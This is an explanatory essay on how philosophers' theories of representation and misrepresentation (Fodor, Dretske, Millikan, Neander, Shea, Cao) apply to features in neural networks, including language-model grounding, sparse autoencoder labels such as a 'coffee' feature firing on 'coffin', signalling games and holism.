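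Hu and colleagues also want to know how components depend on one another. In their example, mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. Either side could keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed this, and an experimenter who did only that and looked only at the final movement might have concluded that neither side mattered.

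Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of activation patching vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use. They also recommend repeating a test across models and stages of training, since a network may keep the same algorithm while different components carry it out. In that case, a claim about the algorithm could remain true even though the claim that H performs one of its steps does not.

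## How a feature could be wrong about something

Interventions can show that later layers use H to recognise horses, but they don't settle whether H was wrong about the 10 other pictures that switched it on or the researcher mislabelled it.

Most philosophers think a state represents something only if it could be wrong about it. A map is wrong if it shows a bridge that doesn't exist. But when a machine at a concert produces smoke, only a person who concludes that the building is burning is wrong, not the smoke. An account of what H represents therefore has to explain when H would be wrong, without just taking the answer from the researcher's label.

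### The disjunction problem

Suppose the 10 false alarms are the only pictures in the collection that show a cow at dusk. H might then represent "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk", and it has higher mutual information with the second.

H carries 0.53 bits about "horse". The wider category covers 110 of the 200 pictures, so before the researcher looks at H, her uncertainty about it is

−0.55 log₂ 0.55 − 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.474 + 0.518 ≈ 0.99 bits

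If H is on, the picture always belongs to the category, so no uncertainty remains. If H is off, 10 of the 100 pictures belong to it (the horses that H missed), which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. H is on half the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.23 bits, and H carries 0.99 − 0.23 = 0.76 bits about "horse or cow at dusk".

If H represented whatever it carried most information about, it would represent "horse or cow at dusk" rather than "horse", and it would have made no false alarms. We can remove the misses in the same way. If the 10 horses that H missed are the only ones photographed from behind, H carries a full bit about "horse not seen from behind, or cow at dusk", and it is right about all 200 pictures. We can always construct a content like this by listing the cases in which H is on, so correlation alone can never show that H was wrong.

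The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in the 1980s as the disjunction problem, named after the "or" in the wider content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that what a state represents could also lie at different points along the causal chain. A brain state that responds to dogs also correlates with the light that dogs reflect and with the image on the retina, and we can't tell from correlation which of these it represents.

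Fodor's own answer was that the mistaken response depends on the correct one, but not the reverse. Cows at dusk would switch H on only because horses do. If H stopped responding to horses, it would also stop responding to cows at dusk, but it could stop responding to the cows and still respond to horses. This would make "horse" the content of H. But the responses may not depend on each other this way in a network. If H responds to a brown outline with four legs, horses and cows at dusk both switch it on because of the outline, and neither response depends on the other.

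The disjunction problem also affects comparisons between networks. Researchers have found that as models grow, they arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when one model learned from text and another from images. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, this happens because the models are all approximating the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity doesn't determine content. If two networks each had a unit that responded to horses and to cows at dusk, the units would match perfectly, but that would not show whether they stood for horses. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues prove that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained.

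### Answers from function

The most influential replies to Fodor appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation in the same way. A state that has the function of representing horses can represent a horse when none is there.

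These theories disagree about which function gives a state its content. Philosophers often compare them by asking what a state in a frog's visual system represents when it triggers the frog's tongue. The frog snaps at small dark things moving across its view. In a pond most of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet an experimenter flicks past.

Dretske, who had earlier defined information as a guarantee, proposed in 1988 that a state represents what a system recruited it to indicate. A system recruits a state by connecting it to some behaviour because of what the state indicates. If the frog's visual state came to control the tongue because it indicated flies, it represents flies and is wrong about the pellet. But in the ponds where frogs evolved, the same state indicated flies, food and small dark moving things. Snapping fed the frog under any of these descriptions, so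 we can't clearly tell from this history which one the state represents. Dretske's theory also works best for learned behaviour, and the frog's reflex is inborn.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, published in 1984, a state represents whatever has to be true for its consumer, the system that uses the state, to do its job in the way that explains why the consumer survived. A frog's tongue and stomach can feed it only if the thing it catches is food, so the state represents food and is wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet. This gives a definite answer, but the frog's eye has no way of checking whether something is food.

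Karen Neander thought that content should fit the way neuroscientists explain vision. They explain the frog's response by the target's size, contrast and movement, not its nutritional value. In her theory, a sensory state represents what the system is supposed to respond to, which for the frog is something small, dark and moving. The pellet meets that description, so the frog's visual system represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The system would have been wrong if something large and still had caused the same state.

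Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory begins with a task that evolution or learning has led a system to perform reliably. A state's content comes from the relation to the world that explains the system's success at that task. The frog's task is to get food. Its state correlates with dark specks, but this explains its success only if we add that most specks are edible. The state's correlation with food at a certain place explains the success directly, so the state represents food at that place and is wrong when the pellet triggers it. Shea agrees with Millikan about the frog, but he also requires the system to exploit a relation such as correlation, while Millikan bases content on what the consumer needs.

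The theories also give different answers for H. Suppose the layers before H pick out large brown shapes with four legs. Neander's approach suggests that H is supposed to respond to such shapes. H would then be right about a cow at dusk, and the network's mistake would come later, when it classified the shape as a horse. On Millikan's approach, H is wrong about the cow, because the later layers give the correct answer only if the picture shows a horse. Shea's approach gives the same result, because H's correlation with horses explains why the network often classifies them correctly. For Dretske, the answer depends on why training connected H to the output "horse".

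### Whether training gives features functions

That question has a fairly precise answer, because gradient descent, the usual method of training, calculates a separate adjustment for each weight. Let *w* be the weight from H to the network's score for "horse". The network turns its total score into a probability *p* that the picture shows a horse. The label *y* is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else. With a common choice of loss, the measure of error that training reduces, each picture changes *w* by

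*η* (*y* − *p*) *H*

where *H* is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose that the researcher's 200 pictures were the training set and that, early in training, *p* is 0.5 for every picture. Each horse that switches H on raises *w* by 0.5*η*, and each cow at dusk lowers it by 0.5*η*. With 90 horses and 10 cows, *w* rises by 45*η* − 5*η* = 40*η*.

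The training record therefore distinguishes two possible contents that correlation could not. H became connected to the "horse" score because it responded to horses, even though it also responded to cows. If a state's function depends on what training strengthened its connections for, H has the function of indicating horses, and it is wrong when it responds to a cow at dusk.

The calculation depends on the labels. If the people who labelled the pictures had also mistaken the cows for horses, all 100 pictures with H on would have raised *w*, by 50*η* in total. The cows would then have helped give H its role, and "horse or cow at dusk" would be a better description of its content, whatever the designers had wanted. If the training set had contained no cows at dusk, the training record would give no reason to prefer "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk".

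Participants in an online debate about misrepresentation in interpretability raised this last difficulty for brains. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never acted against a "horse" state that responded to one. One participant suggested looking at future selection instead, so that the state counts as malfunctioning if something will later correct it, such as a friend who points out the cow's horns. But this makes a present error depend on later events. It also implies that a network whose weights never change again can't make errors of this kind.

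The general argument that training gives parts of a network functions is that gradient descent keeps what lowers the loss, much as natural selection keeps what helps animals survive. In both cases, what a part does helps explain why it is there. But natural selection acts on populations whose members reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. This difference is less of a problem for theories like Shea's, in which learning as well as evolution can give a state its function. Landau and Keren recommend this approach for artificial systems, since a theory that relied on evolution alone would have trouble with any of them.

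A further objection is that training also leaves by-products, like the heart's thump. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models could encode a property that occurred in their data only as random noise. A state does not get a function merely by surviving training, so researchers would have to show that training kept the state because of its effects. Unlike biologists, who can't repeat evolution, they could retrain the network once without the cows at dusk and once without the horses, and see which change stopped a unit like H from becoming connected to "horse". For a large language model, such retraining would be extremely expensive.

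Another participant in the online debate doubted that training puts pressure on individual components. A network could recognise objects well with units that each responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, if it had enough of them and combined them properly. Gradient descent does put pressure on every weight, but each adjustment depends on the current values of the other weights, so training may produce units that are useful only together. It would then make more sense to assign functions to directions or groups of units than to H alone.

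Finally, the loss reflects the designers' goal, and nothing about the network itself requires it to identify horses. This doesn't obviously prevent its states from having functions. A trainer teaches a guide dog to stop at kerbs for its owner's sake, but the dog still acquires a state whose function is to detect kerbs, and that state can be wrong. However, the dog also wants its reward, while the network may not want anything. If content requires a system to have goals of its own, training on a loss is not enough to give the network's states content.

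### Whether a language model's states can be about the world

A language model poses an extra difficulty because it can learn to predict text without ever encountering a horse. In 1990, Harnad described a similar problem for older AI programs, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to.

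Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, whose internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers. They distinguish referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to, from other things called grounding. Linking a word to sensory representations, for example, connects one representation to another but doesn't explain how either refers to anything in the world.

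They illustrate this with an imaginary device that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. A model trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds. Its representations of words would have rich connections to images, sounds and movements. But the model would still only be predicting one piece of data from another, like a model trained on text, so adding a camera doesn't automatically solve the problem. Relations among words don't solve it alone either, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, because many coherent networks of representations are possible and something has to select the one that fits our world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more emphasis on relations, and argues that if language models can refer to anything, they must do so partly through relations.

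The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for reference. A system's states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions.

The informational condition is easier to meet. People write about the world they live in, so patterns in their text carry information about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a language model to a person who has never been near enriched uranium but has read about it. The person's thoughts are still about uranium because a chain of testimony connects them to it. The comparison is imperfect, since most people have had direct contact with many other things, which helps them understand what they read. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper,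 they accept that a language model differs substantially from such a person because it depends completely on other people's reports.

The condition about function is harder, because predicting the next token seems to be a task within language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) attributes this objection to Butlin, who doubted in 2021 that a model's outputs could be meaningful for this reason. To see its force, suppose that 80% of the texts that begin "Bats are" in some context continue with "blind", which is a myth, and that 20% continue with "not blind". A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gives the truth 90% has a loss of

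0.8 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 2.69 bits

Training to predict text favours a model that matches what people write, even where they are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the model may still track the truth as a means of predicting text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that current chatbots go through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that RLHF gives the model the function of producing true statements. States that persist because they help the model do this then have the function of carrying information about the world, and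 a false answer can count as a misrepresentation.

This argument works only where the people doing the ranking know the truth. If they too believe that bats are blind, they will reward the myth, just as training on mislabelled pictures reinforced H's response to cows. The argument also doesn't establish which states have acquired the function. A "horse" feature that formed while the model was learning to predict text gets a function concerning horses only if later training kept or strengthened it because it helped produce true answers.

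Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a more general objection. Teleosemantics became plausible through cases like that of the frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at pellets instead of flies, whether or not anyone judges its performance. People judge a language model's text, so Cojocariu thinks the model merely borrows their connection to the world. A child, by contrast, interacts with cats before she learns the word "cat". In Cojocariu's view, grounding consists in such encounters, which an organism experiences and cares about.

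If that view is right, a system trained only on text can't have grounded states. But it requires more than Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to show, since they say that a state can refer to something without the system understanding it or being conscious. Borrowing doesn't seem to be a decisive objection either. When a child calls a cow a horse and a parent corrects the mistake, the child's concept of a horse is still about horses, even though the correction came from the parent's judgement. Cojocariu could reply that the child has seen the animal and the language model has not. The disagreement is then about whether reference has to start from some direct contact, which the uranium example doesn't settle.

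In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position of the pieces and affect the moves it predicts. The example is convincing partly because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a list of sentences about horses doesn't determine the facts about horses in the same way. Robots may provide a better case. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that learn from images, language and movements together, so that training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully. If a robot misjudges where a cup is, it fails to pick the cup up, much as the frog fails to eat.

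In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how this differs from an ordinary controller, such as one that keeps a machine at a constant temperature. People also select a controller's internal states for guiding successful behaviour. A defender of teleosemantics could accept that such a controller has a simple representation of temperature. But then having representations would be much less impressive, and would tell us little about whether a language model resembles a person.

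### A network with no history

If history gives a state its content, two physically identical systems could differ in what their states represent. Donald Davidson described such a case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact duplicate of a living person, called Swampman. Swampman would walk and talk like the original. But evolution did not shape its brain and it has never learned anything, so on a strictly historical theory its thoughts are not about anything.

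The same could in principle happen to a network. Suppose a random number generator produces the exact weights of the horse classifier. In practice this would never happen, since even 1,000 weights of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. If it did, the new network would contain a unit, H*, that behaved just like H. Every probe would decode the same information from it, and every intervention would have the same effect. But training would not have selected H* for any function. A strict historical theory would therefore imply that H is wrong about cows at dusk, while H* is neither right nor wrong.

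The problem doesn't affect ordinary copies, such as the many copies of a trained model that run at once. When an engineer copies the trained weights to another computer, H's counterpart has its connections because training produced them in the original. The counterpart inherits that history, much as an animal inherits the results of selection on its ancestors.

Some defenders of historical theories accept the verdict about Swampman and say that our intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence. Shea takes a more moderate position. As Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman's states have no settled content when it first appears, but they can acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. The network with random weights could acquire functions this way through further training. If its weights stayed fixed, it would need some other process,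 such as selection by users who kept it because it recognised horses and discarded other networks.

Harding's test for misrepresentation needs only the present network and a task that researchers have chosen, not the network's history, so it gives H and H* the same result. But the standard of success then comes from the researchers' choice of task. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict what the network will do, because the two networks have the same weights and will always do the same thing. It matters more for the claim that H is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on an observer.

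### When the coffee feature activates on coffins

Researchers studying real models face the same choice between an error and a wrong label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined SAE entries from Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. Each of the model's 32 layers had its own SAE with around 32,000 entries, and another language model had written the entries' descriptions.

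Some descriptions were accurate. An entry in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active in passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. But an entry in layer 29 described as "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in the word "coffin". Given the beginning of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers steered strongly against the entry, the model wrote about a casket instead.

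The entry is unlikely to represent coffee and respond to coffins by mistake. In the steering experiment, suppressing it removed the word "coffin" but left the subject of the sentence unchanged, which is what we would expect if the entry represented the letters "coff" rather than a drink or a box. Ronge and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and they found a similar entry labelled "Morocco" that responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel".

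They are more cautious about an entry that supposedly represented exposure to hazards or influential experiences but was also active on "exposure" in photography. The SAE may have combined several concepts in one entry, the description may be wrong, or the steering may have failed. If the SAE caused the error, it would be a mistake to attribute it to the network, since the network may not use that entry as a unit.

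The table sets out what researchers could look for in the "coffee" entry, assuming that the network does use it.

| Test | If the entry represents coffee and is wrong about coffins | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response of later layers to "coffin" | They favour words that suit coffee, such as "cup" | They favour words that suit coffins, or any word with "coff" |
| Removing the entry in texts about coffins | Predictions improve | Predictions get worse or stay the same |
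| Effect of texts about coffins in training | They weakened the entry's connections | They strengthened the connections or had no effect on them |

No single row is conclusive. Removing an entry could improve predictions for an unrelated reason, and the last test works only for theories that base content on training. But if all three had the same result, the alternative would be hard to defend. The funeral experiment is mainly relevant to the top row, since it shows that the entry supports the word "coffin" itself.

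How often a feature is "wrong" under its label is also evidence about whether the label is right. Ronge and colleagues found an entry in layer 15 with a description about climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens. If the description were right, nearly every activation would be an error, so the description is almost certainly wrong. But a high rate of false alarms doesn't always mean the label is wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often represent a predator when there is none, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. If missing a predator is 1,000 times as harmful, an animal does best to flee whenever the chance of one is above 1 in 1,001. Most of its alarms could then be false and still be about predators, because it responds by fleeing, which suits a predator and nothing else nearby. The climate entry would need a comparable effect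 on the model's output for its activations to be about climate change.

The right label may also not exist in any human language. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that language models represent partly or wholly alien contents, because training rewards them for tracking things that help with prediction but that people have had no reason to name. Some apparent errors might then come from labeling such a content with the nearest human category. Ronge and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about labels. Three entries in different layers had the identical description "references to coffee", but each responded differently to the same text. They chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are.

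In the online debate, some participants thought that functions were unnecessary for telling errors from wrong labels. One proposed that a "horse" state's response to a cow at night is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. Someone who confidently expects a horse is wrong, but someone who thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely may just have a state that means "horse or cow at night". This test agrees with the top row of the table, and researchers can apply it without the training history. It handles the bat myth poorly, though, because a model that writes "Bats are blind" may be predicting its text very well, and by this test it has made no error.

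Another participant replied that the distinction may not matter for safety research. If a feature leads to the same action whenever it is active, researchers need to know what it does, and they can call its odd activations either errors or part of its meaning. This is reasonable for a monitor that only has to predict behaviour on familiar inputs, but less so for someone who wants to correct a model. If H is wrong about cows at dusk, they need to improve H, but if H correctly indicates large brown animals, they need to change the later layers that treat every such animal as a horse.

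A third suggestion was to build small models in which researchers know the answer beforehand. They would give a model a noisy signal and a reward that favoured many false alarms from an intermediate detector, as in the case of the prey animal. They could then check whether their methods identified these activations as false alarms or produced a broader label that covered them.

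## Whether a single feature has meaning on its own

Many theories that explain errors by function need to identify what uses a state. This was easy for the frog, because its visual state controls the tongue that feeds its stomach. H has several possible users, because a single unit in the next layer, the whole next layer, and the entire network all respond to it. If only the entire network counts as a user, it is less clear that H means anything by itself.

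### How a signal acquires a meaning

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which arbitrary signals come to mean something. A sender sees the state of the world but cannot act, so it sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both players do well if the act suits the state. Lewis assumed the players choose their strategies rationally. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains, Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the players no longer have to understand what they are doing.

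*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the simplest version, which has two equally likely states (*s*₀ and *s*₁), two signals (*m*₀ and *m*₁) and two acts (*a*₀ and *a*₁). Both players receive a reward of 1 if the act has the same number as the state, and nothing otherwise. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After a win, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

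At first the sender is equally likely to send either signal in either state, so the signals carry no information. Suppose that the first state is *s*₀, the sender draws *m*₀ and the receiver draws *a*₀. They win, and the sender's urn for *s*₀ now holds two *m*₀ balls and one *m*₁ ball. The next time *m*₀ appears, the probability of *s*₀ is

(2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7

This is slightly better than a guess. The table shows how the average information in a signal grows as the sender's urns fill up.

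| Chance of *m*₀ in state *s*₀ | Chance of *m*₀ in state *s*₁ | Bits about the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row has the same probabilities as H and horses. The bottom row is a signalling system, in which the players always win if the receiver has learned the matching rule. The game has other equilibria. If the sender always sends *m*₀ and the receiver always does *a*₀, they win half the time and neither can do better by changing alone. But Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that the urns lead to optimal coordination in the long run.

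The signal *m*₀ goes with state *s*₀ and act *a*₀ in one of the two equally good signalling systems, and with *s*₁ and *a*₁ in the other. Suppose two pairs of players have learned opposite systems and then swap receivers. Each signal still carries 1 bit about the state, and the receiver's act still depends entirely on the signal, but every act is now wrong. So *m*₀ means *s*₀ only because one player sends it in *s*₀ and the other responds in a way that suits *s*₀.

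Training a network resembles this game, with the layers before H as the sender and the layers after it as the receiver. If training had started from different random weights, H might have ended up off for horses and on for everything else, with later layers making the answer "horse" more likely when H was off. The network would have worked just as well. If someone moved the layers after H from one version of the network to the other, those layers would use H's information to produce the wrong answers.

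Freeborn focuses mainly on signals with several parts, which bear directly on whether a part can have its own meaning. Suppose a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit, each equally often. One sender signals whether the outfit is a dress or a suit, and another signals its colour. Each signal carries 1 bit, and together they carry the 2 bits needed to identify the outfit. To an observer of the senders, one of the colour signals clearly means "red".

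The standard receiver, however, learns a separate response to each of the four pairs of signals, so "red" has no meaning of its own for it. If the sender of colours switches to new signals, every pair is new, and the receiver also loses what it had learned about dresses and suits. Freeborn constructs another receiver that learns from each signal separately, so it keeps the information in one when the other is lost. That receiver could be described as a simple neural network.

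### Which part of a network could be the receiver

The receiver in these games needs only a rule that feedback can change. The philosopher Rosa Cao set a higher standard in a 2012 paper about the brain. She argued that a system supports genuine semantic information only if its receiver is competent, meaning it can use the signals to gain rewards from its environment, and has some flexibility in how it responds to them. A domino hit by another domino meets neither condition, since it has no rewards to gain and can only fall.

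Cao considered several possible receivers of signals in the brain, including single cells and groups of cells. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote her as saying that a receiver at a single synapse would have a "claustrophobically small" world, because the signal would represent little more than that a cell is active. She compared a neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without knowing the language. A neuron's activity may correlate well with something outside the body, but the neuron responds only to local conditions, which evolution has coordinated with what benefits the animal. Cao concluded that signalling between single neurons is at best weakly semantic, and that genuine representation of the world requires the whole organism to be the receiver.

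Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, reaches a similar view of neurons from the principle that a signal has semantic properties only if something's interests justify the response to it. Some bacteria release a molecule when many of their kind are nearby, and neighbours that detect it may help to form a film that keeps the colony close to nutrients. This response serves the bacteria's evolutionary interests. Most neurons do not divide, so they have no descendants for natural selection to act on and therefore no evolutionary interests. A single neuron also contributes so little to most behaviour that an observer can seldom tell which goal its firing serves.

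Hutto and Myin go further and deny that any part of the brain sends or receives content. In their view, neural activity is sensitive to the world without representing it. They reach this view by combining Cao's account of neurons with their own reasons for rejecting standard teleosemantics. Cao's argument alone does not imply it, because she allows parts of the brain some minimal semantic information. In a comment on their article, Eric Thomson replied that physiologists routinely measure the information in internal states and use it to explain behaviour, and that psychology has done poorly when it ignored such states.

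Cao was writing about brains, so extending her conditions to an artificial network takes some judgement. Suppose K is a unit in the next layer that responds to H. K multiplies H by a weight, adds its other inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. This gives it a little flexibility. If K is a unit for zebras, for example, it might respond to H only when another unit has detected stripes. But K doesn't act on the world, and the only thing resembling a reward is an adjustment to its weights during training. So K is in much the same position as Cao's neuron.

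A whole layer can respond to H in more ways, because it combines H with many other signals, but it still only turns one list of numbers into another. The whole horse classifier meets Cao's conditions only weakly. People can mark its answers as right or wrong, but it always gives the same answer to the same picture, and it gains nothing from being right once training is over.

A program that learns a game by playing it comes closer to being competent in Cao's sense. It chooses between actions that affect what happens next, and its training rewards depend on the results. A language model that can run programs or search the web is also flexible, since it may respond differently to the same sentence when its instructions change. Whether either system is competent depends on whether a number in a training procedure counts as a reward for the system.

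This extension of her argument makes the whole system a better candidate for the receiver than any of its parts. H can still be relevant to what the system represents. Cao thinks any particular set of neurons contributes only a little to an organism's response. In a neural network, however, a single unit or direction can contribute a lot, as the refusal direction does in language models. H may therefore have a clear role in how the whole network responds to horses, even if it gives K no information about them.

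### How the receiver affects the amount of information

Rathkopf doubts that neuroscientists can separate the amount of information a signal carries from the signal's meaning and receiver. If carrying information only meant correlating with something, almost any two neurons in a brain would carry information about each other, and a high rate would not be a sign of good performance. Yet neuroscientists treat information rates as measures of performance. In a standard set of estimates, a frog's auditory neuron transmits 133 bits a second and a cricket's sensory neuron 294. The frog's neuron is more efficient, because its rate is 90% of the entropy of its firing without a characteristic stimulus, compared with 50% for the cricket's. To obtain such figures, experimenters have to choose the kind of stimulus to which the neuron is best attuned, so they need some idea of the neuron's function before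 they can measure its performance.

The receiver affects the quantity more directly. The cell in the earlier example could transmit up to 1,000 bits a second, but a receiver that responded only to the number of impulses could distinguish just 1,001 cases, from 0 to 1,000. It could therefore get at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits a second. Mutual information with the full pattern would be the wrong measure of what reaches this receiver.

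### Content from relations among states

The accounts so far base a state's content on its connections to the world and to a receiver. Another approach bases it on relations among the states themselves. A dot on a map can stand for a town because its distances from the other dots are proportional to the town's distances from the other towns. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed in 2004 that mental states represent things through a similar structural correspondence, with relations among the states mirroring relations among the things. A single state might then have no content apart from the others, just as a lone dot on a blank page would represent nothing.

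*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues (2024) about the language model GPT-2. When the model processes the names of weekdays, a cluster of sparse autoencoder entries reconstructs activations that lie around a circle, just as the days themselves form a cycle. Anders Søgaard has argued that language models can learn many such correspondences from text alone, and that these could help ground the meanings of words.

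The usual objection is that correspondences are too easy to find. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to pair seven states with seven days, and 14 of them put the days in order around the circle, since the week can start at any of seven points and run in either direction. If correlation has already settled which state goes with which day, a random arrangement would have a 1 in 360 chance of being in the right order, so finding that order is evidence of structure. But if researchers choose the pairing after seeing the circle, they can always find one that fits, and they could fit the seven notes of a repeating musical scale just as well.

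In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem against Bertrand Russell. Some relation orders any seven things in a cycle, even if it is only an arbitrary list of which comes after which. So a correspondence alone shows little more than that there are enough states.

Shea's theory avoids this because the relation it requires a system to exploit can be a correspondence as well as a correlation. In 2026, Iwan Williams argued similarly that a correspondence with the world could give a language model's states content if it helped explain the model's success at a task, though it is hard to say which real-world tasks a text-only system performs. Engels and colleagues looked for this kind of use by intervening on the circles in two larger models while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They found evidence that the models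 use the circles to compute the answers. The relation that matters there is one step around the circle, and an arbitrary list would not explain why the answers were right.

### Whether meanings come in separable units

If a feature's content depends on its relations to other features, a complete account of it would have to mention many of them. Holism is the view that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models fit this view because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. He is describing the theory of meaning that seems to be built into the models, and he leaves open whether that theory is true.

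Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to an earlier version of this view. They argued that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, with nothing to decide which space is right. Grindrod replies that the network of relations is what matters, and that two spaces represent a word's meaning similarly to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

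SAEs seem to support a rival view that Grindrod calls feature composition, on which the meaning of "king" is made up of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each with its own meaning. An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so the features appear to be parts of it. Grindrod responds with an analogy. If someone printed every English word on a separate sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and combining them could rebuild all the words. Yet each strip would be part of a printed word, not part of the word's meaning.

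Grindrod then looks at examples of SAE features. In one small model, four features contribute noticeably to the activation for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", another to the ending "-ing", a third to words that predict "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs involving the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the feature for "grow" alone contains nearly all of the word's meaning. In a random sample from a larger model, he finds features for roofing materials, aviation regulations and video compression, which are too specific to be the basic ingredients of other meanings.

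Fodor's "residuum problem" raises a further difficulty in principle. If "red" is composed of "colour" and something else, we should be able to remove "colour" and keep the rest. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours seems to be a colour already. The problem is harder for features that vary in strength, because it is unclear what half of "royal" would contribute to "king".

Grindrod concludes that features are not more basic than words, and that holists can add them to the same network of relations. This requires features to be separate and countable, but directions are continuous, so another always lies between any two. Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". That is reasonable for this pair but weaker for shades of colour, and it concerns what people find meaningful rather than what a model does with the direction.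 Explaining a feature's meaning by its nearest neighbours also runs into Newman's problem, because a network of relations does not by itself determine what it is about.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related criticism in 2024. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he rejects the stronger hypothesis that a network's whole computation consists of such directions interacting, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter. The counter has a precise role, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output, so a list of inputs on which it is high would reveal little about what it does.

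Smith also doubts that everything a network knows has its own feature. A chess program could always move its knights legally even if none of its internal states represents the rule for knights, because many separate mechanisms could together produce legal moves. A feature's role may also vary with context. In small models he studied, some features helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested more specific meanings. Someone who labeled the features from those texts would miss this role. These examples don't show how common such cases are, but they explain why a long catalogue of features could leave out much of what a network does.

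A former interpretability researcher has expressed a further doubt, which is that the features people discuss are usually not the basic elements of a network's computation. Even in tiny networks those elements can be hard to identify. One part of the small network that learned modular addition appears to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. He first confirmed this with colleagues by checking all possible inputs, which did not explain how the network did it. He then suggested that it approximated two squares and took their difference, because

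(*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4 = *xy*

Later work found that the network was instead approximating an integral of trigonometric functions. Each description fits the product, but only the last identifies how this network computes it. Nobody has explanations this detailed for large language models.

### Features that split

The units an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary, which weakens the support SAEs give to the idea that meanings are separable. Leask and colleagues cite a case in which a small SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded characters.

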